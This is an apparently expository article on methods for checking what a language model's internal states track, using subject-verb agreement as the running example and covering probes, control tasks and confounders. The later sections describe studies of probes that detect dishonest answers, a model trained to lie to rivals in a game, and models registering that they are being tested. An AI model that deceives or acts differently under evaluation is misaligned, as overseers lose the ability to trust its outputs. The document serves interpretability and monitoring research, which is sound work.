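# Verifying what a neural network's internal representations track

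## What it means for an internal state to track a feature

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers chosen by a training process rather than a programmer. It turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations. Researchers often report that a pattern in the results of these calculations represents something, such as the grammatical number of a noun, the position of a piece in a board game, or the truth of a statement. Mechanistic interpretability is the field in which researchers make and test such claims. Verifying a claim means checking whether the pattern tracks the property itself or only something that accompanies it, and whether the network uses the pattern.

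### Layers, activations and the reasons for reading them

Many of the clearest cases come from language models, which are networks that predict missing or upcoming words. A convenient example is Pythia-70m, a small open model at the centre of a detailed study by Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table of 50,304 entries, each a list of 512 numbers. The lists then pass through six layers, and each layer adds something to the list at every position. One part of a layer, called attention, copies information from earlier positions to later ones. The other part works on each position by itself. After the last layer, the model compares the list at the final position with every token in its vocabulary and converts the results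 into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector (the list of numbers) that the network computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. For a five-word phrase with one token per word, Pythia-70m computes thirty such vectors, which contain more than 15,000 numbers in total, none of them labeled.

People want to read activations because outputs alone rarely explain an error. A conventional program leaves a trace in which a programmer can find the faulty step. Language models leave nothing comparable, as Solinsky and Pakhomov point out, so developers retrain the model or reword the prompt, which tends to fix single instances without removing the cause. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* uses a toy case to show what a better explanation could look like. Suppose that BERT, a language model from 2018, marks the sentence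 "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. If true, this would locate the fault, but researchers can check it only after defining what it means for a network to mistake a noun for a verb.

### The running example

In English a present-tense verb agrees with its subject, so a competent language model completes "The keys near the cabinet" with "are". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular and can favor the wrong form, "is". Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, call such a noun an attractor. The usual test, which *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) also describes, counts the model as correct if it gives the agreeing verb form a higher probability than the other form. A stricter version in *Learning from Context* (2026) takes a sentence such as "The key near the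 cabinets is still here" and makes the subject plural without changing the other nouns. The model passes only if it gives the higher probability to "is" in the original sentence and to "are" in the changed one.

A model that passes the stricter test must have different activations for the two sentences, because it computes the verb from them and identical activations would produce the same verb. This follows from how the network is built, but showing that a particular state tracks the subject's number requires an experiment. To track the number, the state must vary reliably with the number over a stated range of inputs, and not only through some other property that correlates with it.

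Researchers usually call such a state a "representation", but the word is ambiguous. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that engineers apply it to more or less any useful internal encoding, whereas philosophers reserve it for states that do more than correlate with something. In the engineers' sense, the claim that a network represents number is close to trivial.

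### Harding's three criteria

Harding tries to make the stronger notion testable. She divides a network at a chosen point into an upstream part, which turns each input into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns that activation into an output. The activations for all of a task's inputs form a pattern, and she proposes that this pattern represents a property if it meets three criteria. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible in principle for an individual activation to misrepresent the property.

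Information here has its technical meaning. Write Z for the subject's number and h for the activation. The mutual information between them is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the number before anyone looks at the activation and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the sentences have plural subjects, H(Z) is one bit. An activation that settles the matter every time leaves no uncertainty, so it carries the full bit; an activation unrelated to number carries nothing. In practice researchers estimate this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from activations. Note that the quantity belongs to the whole pattern. A single vector, taken alone, is informative only relative to some way of decoding the rest.

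However, a state can easily carry information that the network doesn't use. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that more of Pythia-70m's internal components mark plural nouns than affect the verb. The use criterion is meant to exclude marks that have no effect, and Harding tests it by changing the activation and observing the output.

A network whose activations carry no information about grammatical number fails to represent it, but does not misrepresent it. Giulianelli and colleagues found something close to a real case of misrepresentation in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. They trained probes to read number from the network's internal states, then compared sentences where it chose the right verb with sentences where it chose the wrong one. In the second group, the probes already did worse at the subject itself, before any attractor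 had appeared, and their accuracy fell below chance after the attractor. Because there are only two options, below-chance accuracy means the probes read the opposite number more often than the correct one, so the signal had not merely faded. When the researchers nudged the state just after the subject towards the correct number, agreement accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, which removes about a third of the errors. Some of this gain may come from strengthening a correct but weak state rather than reversing a wrong one.

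Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success and failure. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who never leaves them. The objection is fair as a point about explanation, but Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, and the second map does contain errors. Yetman's other objection matters more in practice. Harding ties representation to a single task, while a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. Likewise, a state that tracks number should matter wherever number matters, so evidence from one kind of sentence supports only a narrow version of the claim.

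### Carrying, being usable, being used

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes three levels at which people use the word "representation". At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a heart rate represents excitement. Level 2 requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format the system could exploit, or both. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but only in a form that needs much further processing. Level 3 requires that the state affect what happens downstream.

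Harding's information criterion belongs to Level 1 and her use criterion to Level 3. She has no separate criterion for Level 2, but she includes it by considering only decoding methods that the rest of the network could plausibly use. Baker and colleagues stress that the levels are not a ranking, since each suits a different kind of research. But the claim that a model tracks the subject's number to choose its verb is a Level 3 claim, and a probe alone cannot establish it.

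Their example of prism glasses shows what Level 1 leaves out. A person puts on glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, and reaches to the left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that the visual system has misrepresented where the object is, even though its internal states carry exactly as much information about location as before, because every location still produces its own distinct state.

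The same thing could happen with number. Imagine a network damaged so that every singular subject produces the state that plural subjects used to produce, and the reverse. The mutual information between the state and the subject's number would still be one bit, and a newly trained probe could decode the number perfectly, but the network would write "The keys near the cabinet is". To call this a mistake, a researcher needs more than these statistics and has to consider either what the state is supposed to do or how the downstream part of the network responds to it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the glasses may be a case of "misuse", in which the information is sound and usable but leads to the wrong movement.

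### Three senses of normal operation

Showing that a state can affect the output is not enough either. Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few components from a large learned set. When they switched on one component in the fifth layer by hand, it strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs in sentences such as "The man that the dog sees". But without intervention, the component's value in these sentences followed the number of the embedded noun ("dog") and not that of the main subject ("man"), and the model did not use it for agreement with the main subject.

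A claim that an internal state tracks a feature has to be about the model's normal operation, which can mean at least three things. The most familiar is operation on ordinary inputs, the kind of text people run the model on. Controlled test sentences are a poor sample of that text. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used sentences built on a uniform template, and they acknowledge that in natural text other factors, such as habitual word pairings, might influence how the model conjugates the verb.

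Normal operation can also mean that internal states lie within their natural range, the region of activation space that ordinary inputs reach. Editing activations can move them outside this range even when the input is an ordinary sentence. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common editing methods push activations outside the range, where the network may reach the expected output by a route it never otherwise takes. Researchers still treat the results as evidence about the natural mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) stresses that this assumes the model could plausibly be in the edited state.

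The remaining sense, from philosophy, concerns the conditions under which a state does the job it was selected or trained for. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes theories on which a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, possibly those of evolution or of training. This sense allows a state to misrepresent. If a horse in bad light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, Landau and Keren explain, correlation alone cannot determine whether the state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in bad light"; philosophers who appeal to function try to settle this by identifying what the state is for. The answer is less clear for language models because, as Harding notes, they go through several stages of training with different objectives.

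A test can satisfy one sense while violating another. For example, a model deployed in a new setting may receive inputs that are ordinary there but were rare in its training.

### A template for the claim

A testable claim therefore has to specify which state, at which layer and position, tracks which feature, over which inputs, for which task, and against which rival features. A claim about "BERT's representation of number" that names no layer or position could be true or false depending on where one looks. Hao and Linzen found that subject number in BERT is first encoded at the subject's position and later at the verb's. Reversing the encoded number at every position in layer 8 cut the accuracy of verb choices from 91.7% to 15.4%, while reversing it only at the subject's position left accuracy at 57.5%.

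The table fills in the template for a component that Solinsky and Pakhomov identified in Pythia-70m. They say the model uses this component only when other words separate the subject and verb.

| Part of the claim | Subject number in "The keys near the cabinet" |
|---|---|
| State | The strength of one component (number 429) of the attention output |
| Layer and position | Fifth of six layers, at the last word before the verb ("cabinet") |
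| Feature | Whether the main subject is plural |
| Inputs | Present-tense English sentences with a phrase or clause between subject and verb |
| Task | Giving the agreeing verb form the higher probability |
| Rivals | Number of the nearest noun; presence of any plural noun; plural nouns for people; form of the coming verb |

Almost all the number components that Solinsky and Pakhomov found, in Pythia-70m and in the larger Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones, as if singular were the default. The feature is therefore "plural" rather than "singular or plural". This makes it hard to distinguish misrepresentation from absence, because a plural noun that the model fails to mark as plural looks the same as a noun it registers as singular.

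Some rival features are easy to separate from the subject's number. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) groups its test sentences by the number of both nouns. "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinets" cannot show whether a state tracks the number of the subject or of the neighbouring noun, but "The keys near the cabinet" and "The key near the cabinets" can. A state might also track words for people, since one of the plural components in Pythia-70m responds mainly to words like "children" and "women". The form of the verb the model is about to predict is the hardest to separate, because it differs from the subject's number only when the model makes an error.

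Several results would count against the claim. If the component rose for "The key near the cabinets" and stayed low for "The keys near the cabinet", it would be tracking the nearest noun. If its values for singular and plural subjects largely overlapped in unedited runs, it would not be tracking number. Solinsky and Pakhomov discarded components for this reason, keeping only those with a separation score above 0.7 or below −0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. If lowering the component to its usual singular value in "The keys near the cabinet" did not shift probability from "are" towards "is", the claim that the network uses the component would fail for that sentence. A shift from "is" and "are" to "was" and "were" would not support the claim either, because the edit would then have disturbed tense.

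An edit that has no effect on the verb shows only that the verb doesn't depend on the edited state. The model may still be tracking the subject's number somewhere else. Hao and Linzen found that in sentences with a second clue to the subject's number, such as an embedded verb that agrees with it, editing the state at the subject's position alone had no effect, because BERT also encoded the number at other positions.

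## Training a probe and judging its score

Before asking whether a model uses a state, researchers check whether the state contains information about the feature. They train a probe on recorded activations and measure how well it predicts the feature on new inputs. Training the probe is easy, but its score is harder to interpret because it depends on the probe and the data as well as the network.

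### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Pythia-70m's activations encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. She writes a few thousand sentence openings like "The keys near the cabinet", half of them with plural subjects, and labels each one 1 for plural or 0 for singular. She runs them through the model and saves the activation at every layer and word. Then she divides the openings into a training set for fitting probes, a validation set for choosing between them, and a test set that she doesn't use until the end.

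When she divides the items into training and test sets, she should keep those that share material together. If "The keys near the cabinet" is in the training set and "The keys near the cabinets" is in the test set, a probe can do well just by recognising "keys". In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on activations from the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering. Each probe predicted, from a single activation, whether copying it into another run would make the model answer correctly. Because activations from one chain of reasoning resemble each other, the researchers split the data by question into five groups, called folds, and scored each fold with a probe trained on the other four.

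The researcher also has to choose a layer and a position. A five-word phrase in Pythia-70m offers thirty combinations of the two, and if she picks the best one on the test set, part of its lead over the others will be luck. She should choose on the validation set and use the test set once.

The most common probe is logistic regression. It converts an activation into a probability that the subject is plural:

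p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the activation after rescaling, so that each dimension has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training set; w is a vector with one weight per dimension, and b is a constant. Training finds the w and b that minimise

J = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (α/2)‖w‖²

where y is the label and the sum runs over the n training items. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which grows when the probe gives the true label a low probability. The second discourages large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, α, on validation data.

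A difference-of-means probe needs no such fitting. The researcher averages the activations for plural subjects (μ₊) and for singular ones (μ₋), and scores a new activation h by how far it lies along the line between them:

d = μ₊ − μ₋, score(h) = d·h

The two probes can point in different directions. Suppose an activation has two dimensions, where the first contains the subject's number plus some noise and the second contains only the same noise. Logistic regression will subtract the second from the first, giving weight to a dimension unrelated to number, while the difference of means will ignore it. The direction of the difference of means also varies less between training sets. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.82 on one model and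 0.84 on the other for the logistic weights, against 0.99 for the difference of means. Logistic weights are therefore useful for classifying activations, but they don't describe well how the two groups differ.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test items that the probe labels correctly. It is easy to interpret when the classes are balanced but misleading when they are not. In the activations that Mehrafarin and Konstas took from Llama 3.1 8B, 17% were positive cases, so a probe that labeled every activation negative would have been 83% accurate.

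They reported AUROC instead, which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

If three plural subjects score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two singular ones score 0.6 and 0.1, there are six plural-singular pairs. The probe ranks five of them correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the probe separates the classes perfectly but in reverse. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it requires no threshold and doesn't depend on how common positives are. However, it doesn't measure how many false alarms a probe would raise in use.

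### From loss to information

A probe's loss also puts a floor under the mutual information between number and activation, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). Researchers can't compute this quantity directly, because nobody knows the true probability p of each label given an activation. The probe supplies an estimate, q. Its expected loss on new items, measured in bits, is

CE = −E[log₂ q(Z | h)] = H(Z | h) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

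The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The loss therefore can't fall below H(Z | h), which gives the bound that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed as the basis for probing:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − CE

With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe reaches a loss of 0.2 bits on held-out sentences, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about grammatical number. (Most software reports loss in nats, and 0.2 bits is about 0.14 nats.) The loss is estimated from a finite test set, so the bound has a margin of error.

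Very different probes can have the same loss. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 87% never makes a mistake and has a loss of 0.2 bits. The loss is also 0.2 bits for a probe that is right and practically certain on 99 items but gives the right answer a one-in-a-million probability on the hundredth. The second probe is overconfident, and correcting its probabilities would tighten the bound.

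The probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in the activation. A loss of 1 bit makes that bound zero, but the activation might still carry the full bit in a form the probe can't read. A high bound doesn't show that the network processed the information either. At the word "keys", the model's lookup table already determines the grammatical number before the first layer runs. Pimentel and colleagues proved a general version of this point: if a model gives every sentence its own distinct activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

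### Control tasks

If the activation at "keys" identified only the word, a large enough probe could still score very well by memorising which words are plural nouns. The score would then reflect what the probe had learned, even though the network had not sorted its nouns into singular and plural.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. Because these tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

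| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probe scored only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags but more than twenty points higher on the random ones, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which would help a probe tag them even if the layer didn't represent parts of speech.

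To apply this to number, a researcher would toss a coin to label each noun singular or plural, so "key" and "keys" might both count as plural. The test is informative only if the same nouns appear in the training and test sets. If every test noun is new, memorising words doesn't help with the real task either, so testing only on new nouns is a simpler defence against memorisation where the data allow it.

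Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though much of knowing a language is memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probing method that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. In explaining this, the paper questions the assumption that the model itself contributes nothing to performance on the random task.

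Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, presents selectivity as a check on whether high accuracy reflects the probe's capacity. Researchers now also adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. Mehrafarin and Konstas knew that activations from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. They shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, the control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the real probes.

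A cruder control gives each example its own random label. In *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, probes trained this way never exceeded 53% accuracy at any layer, while probes for the real distinction peaked at 99% or more. But even a probe that memorized all its training labels would score near chance on held-out examples, because their random labels can't be predicted. The control can expose a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn rather than from the representation.

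### Random networks and input embeddings

Probing an untrained network is another way to find out what training contributed. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's contextual layers with untrained ones, a linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, almost as many as on ELMo's trained second layer. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can undo much of the scrambling.

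A random network's score is therefore a baseline to subtract, and can't be assumed to be zero. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looked for a signature of memorised text in Pythia-70m and found that a randomly initialised copy produced about three fifths of the average effect. The most useful part of the comparison was the difference between layers, which an average would have hidden. In the random copy the effect peaked at the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, while in the trained model it peaked at the fourth.

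A single random network is also an unreliable baseline, because probe scores vary from one random network to another. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed networks trained on recordings of brain activity, found that the scores of two random versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 in the worst case. On sleep staging, three of the six trained models did no better than their random versions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) addresses this variation with a significance test that compares probes on the trained network with probes on 100 random ones. If training had added nothing, the trained network would have only about a 1 in 101 chance of beating all 100.

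The input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer, provide a different baseline. Subtracting the score of a probe on the embeddings from the score of a probe on a later activation can hide information that the activation adds. Suppose an activation recorded grammatical number only for nouns like "sheep", which look the same in the singular and the plural. A probe on this activation would do worse than a probe on the embeddings, so the difference would be negative, even though the activation holds exactly the information that the word's form doesn't provide.

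Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solved this by giving the probe both vectors. With B for the input embedding and h for the activation, they compute

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance (here, its negative loss) and the zeros stand in for the missing activation. The result estimates how much h adds to what a probe of the chosen type can already get from B. On ELMo, simple subtraction put part-of-speech information at 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second; conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline was the loss of information that the embeddings already contained. The same happened in RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, where part-of-speech information beyond the embeddings lasted into much deeper layers than the plain scores suggested.

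For subject number, the comparison is most informative at "cabinet" in "The keys near the cabinet". The embedding of "cabinet" has no information about "keys", so any improvement in the probe's score there must come from context. Recent studies also use a simpler input baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained its classifier on short character sequences from the text alone, to see how much it could predict without the model.

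### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, took a different approach and measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online code, she sends a first block of t₁ labels at full price. Both of them then train the same probe on it, use the probe to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels, the total is

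L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1 | its activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on all blocks up to the i-th. Take 1,000 balanced labels for number, which would cost 1,000 bits uncompressed. If the first 100 cost 100 bits, the next 100 cost 0.4 bits each and the other 800 cost 0.2 bits each, the total is 300 bits. A probe that needed most of the data before it improved would end with the same accuracy and a much longer code. A second method, the variational code, charges directly for the complexity of the probe's weights, and in their experiments the two agreed.

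Codelength gave the right result in a case where accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's embedding layer, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Codelength was also more stable across random seeds. With one seed, the probe was more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second, and with another seed the order reversed, but the two layers' codelengths remained clearly different.

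The idea that a good representation should let a probe learn from few examples is easy to test without computing a code. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* cut its labels to a tenth and found no advantage for trained networks over random ones.

### The dispute over simple probes

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because a probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound on the information present. They see no real difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes it, since the probe could not predict number from activations that carried no information about it.

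But their own theorem creates a problem for this position. If an activation never contains more information than the sentence, a perfect probe would give the same answer for every layer that preserves the input, and for a random network too. They accept this, conclude that perfect probes would reveal facts about language and not about the network, and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the readable version, but decrypting it is still useful. They prefer to measure usable information, the reduction in uncertainty that a probe from a stated family, such as linear functions, can achieve.

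One argument for simple probes is that their success is surprising. If a linear probe can read grammatical number from the fifth layer of a highly nonlinear network, the activations there are arranged in an orderly way, and later layers could probably read number from them too. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, caution that most transformations between layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe is only a rough stand-in for what the rest of the network can do. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, add that linear probes may misjudge representations that need curved boundaries. Their part-of-speech results support this only mildly, since the representations from four of the five models they examined were linearly separable, and a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of the training data for the fifth.

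Results on current models are similarly mixed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Nonlinear probes usually did little or no better than linear ones, but when the open model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, they reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for linear probes. In the same setting, they did worse than linear probes at predicting the model's success rate.

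The most sensible solution, from Ivanova and colleagues, is to choose the probe based on the claim being tested. Someone who wants to know whether Pythia-70m's activations contain the subject's number in any form should use the strongest probe available. Someone who claims that the number is in a format the model could readily use needs a restricted probe and a reason for the restriction. It helps to train several probes of varying complexity. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, recommend plotting accuracy and selectivity against the probe's complexity. If selectivity begins to fall as accuracy rises, the extra accuracy may well come from the probe.

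### How few positive examples are enough

Labelled examples of grammatical number are easy to produce. For rarer features, such as a model deliberately giving a false answer, a researcher may have only a handful of positive cases and thousands of negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether it helps to discard most of the negatives to balance the classes. They used probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, and to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B in cases where the model had answered correctly before someone pressured it to give a false answer.

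With 1 to 10 positive examples, keeping the extra negatives raised the average AUROC over balanced training, by 0.045 for spam (1,750 negatives) and 0.055 for dishonesty (340 negatives). These averages cover the five best kinds of probe over ten random seeds. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost disappeared. Adding synthetic positives written by another language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made performance worse.

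These gains are relative to another way of training, so they don't guarantee that a probe trained on three positive examples is reliable. The advantage also didn't clearly carry over to new data. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages, training with many negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about three percentage points. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern model. They also used fixed settings and a single layer per model, because with so few positives they had none to spare for validation.

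### Reporting uncertainty

A probe's score varies for several reasons, and an error bar usually covers only some of them. The random seed matters most for nonlinear probes, because their training can reach different solutions. Zhou and Srikumar saw the accuracy of one classifier vary by about 8% between runs, so they averaged over ten runs. Logistic regression with a penalty on its weights has a single best solution, so the seed affects its score only by changing how the data is split.

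If researchers train many probes and keep the best, the choice adds uncertainty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained probes with 100 random seeds, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and estimated how much the test result would change with a different 100 seeds. That estimate doesn't cover the noise from a limited test set, which can be larger. A probe that gets 95% of 200 independent sentences right has a 95% confidence interval of roughly three points either way, however many seeds produce that score. Sentences built from the same template are not independent, so the true interval is wider, and a researcher should estimate it by resampling whole templates instead of single sentences.

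A small spread in scores on familiar data can also be falsely reassuring. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) probed eleven models for whether their answers were correct, using three seeds and keeping each question within one fold. The standard deviation of the AUROC was below 0.02 for ten of the models. When the probes were tested on a different dataset, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20 for two of them.

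The wording of the examples can matter more than either seeds or sample size. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined difference-of-means probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested. He presented the same tasks in 36 combinations of wording, each contrasting a test with ordinary use. Across four models of increasing size, the correlation between size and probe score ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive depending on the wording. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. Adding wordings would have made the ranking of models much more reliable, while adding tasks would barely have helped. For subject number, this means that a few hundred sentences covering many constructions are better than ten thousand of the form "The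 keys near the cabinet", and that a reported score should include its spread across constructions.

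## Ruling out features that merely correlate with the intended one

A probe learns to predict labels, and it can use any property that correlates with them. If the researcher meant to measure a different property, the one the probe uses is a confounder. The probe can still score well on held-out data if the confounder correlates with the intended feature there too. Control tasks and untrained networks won't expose the problem, because the model may well have computed the confounder and encoded it clearly. Probes for truth and lying are the best-studied case, since many properties correlate with truth.

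### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and found that the probes worked on subjects left out of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on LLaMA 30b, an open language model. Accuracy was 81–83% on scientific facts and 72–77% on statements about companies, depending on the layer. When they negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41% on the facts and 43–56% on the companies, where guessing would give about 50%.

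A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, because it would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the affirmative version right. The real probes scored between that and chance, so negation did affect whatever they tracked, but not in the way it affects truth. Further training on all the affirmative statements, plus negated statements from the other subject, raised accuracy only to 53–60% on negated facts and 57–63% on negated statements about companies.

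Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could have learned instead of truth, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". They argue that this problem is partly unavoidable because researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and for those, truth and common belief nearly always match.

Doing without labels does not solve this. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, gives a probe a statement and its negation and trains it to minimise

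L = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two. The first term is small if they add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. But a probe that gives 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one has no loss at all. In the reconstruction by Levinstein and Herrmann, the probes found almost exactly this solution at two of the three layers. At one of them the average output was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, and accuracy on truth was 57%.

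Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, addressed the failure on negated statements and reported a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) treated negation as dealt with and examined whether truth probes carry over to conversations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that it is easy to add negated sentences to a dataset but harder to remove the other properties that coincide with truth.

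### Why a probe can end up backwards

A small example shows how a confounder gets into a probe. Suppose an activation h has two dimensions. The first is a·t, where t is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second is b·c, where c is +1 if the answer obeys the instructions in the prompt and −1 if it doesn't. In the training data every true answer is obedient and every false answer is not, so c always equals t. A difference-of-means probe then has the direction d = (2a, 2b), and its score is

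d·h = 2a²t + 2b²c

Suppose it is then tested on answers where the true ones break the instructions and the false ones obey them, so that c = −t. The score becomes 2(a² − b²)t. If the model encodes obedience more strongly than truth (b > a), every false answer scores above every true one and the AUROC is 0, even though the first dimension still separates true from false perfectly. A slight change in a or b could turn the 0 into a 1. Noise in real activations produces values in between.

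Balancing the training data removes the confounder in this example. If half the training items have c = t and half have c = −t, obedience averages to zero among both true and false answers. The direction becomes (2a, 0), so the score no longer depends on obedience.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated both effects in a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it always gave rivals the false answer, and then trained a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies only. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so no score on such data can distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks the prescribed answer. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC for the true bit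 was 0.006.

It would be easy to conclude that the model had hidden or erased the truth. But an uninformative probe would score about 0.5, and this one could not put nearly every pair of cases in the wrong order without information about the bit. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the same probe scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe that Jayabahu trained on conversations with allies and rivals together reached 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations. (This probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt contains the bit, it may be reading a retained copy of the input.)

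Inverting the first probe would not have fixed it, because it would then fail with allies. A low AUROC is a clue that the probe tracks something negatively correlated with truth in that test.

### Lie detectors and role-play

Role-play is a good place to look for cases where the intended feature and a correlated one diverge. A language model told to play a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat, and whether a lie detector flags this depends on what the detector tracks. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a large scale.

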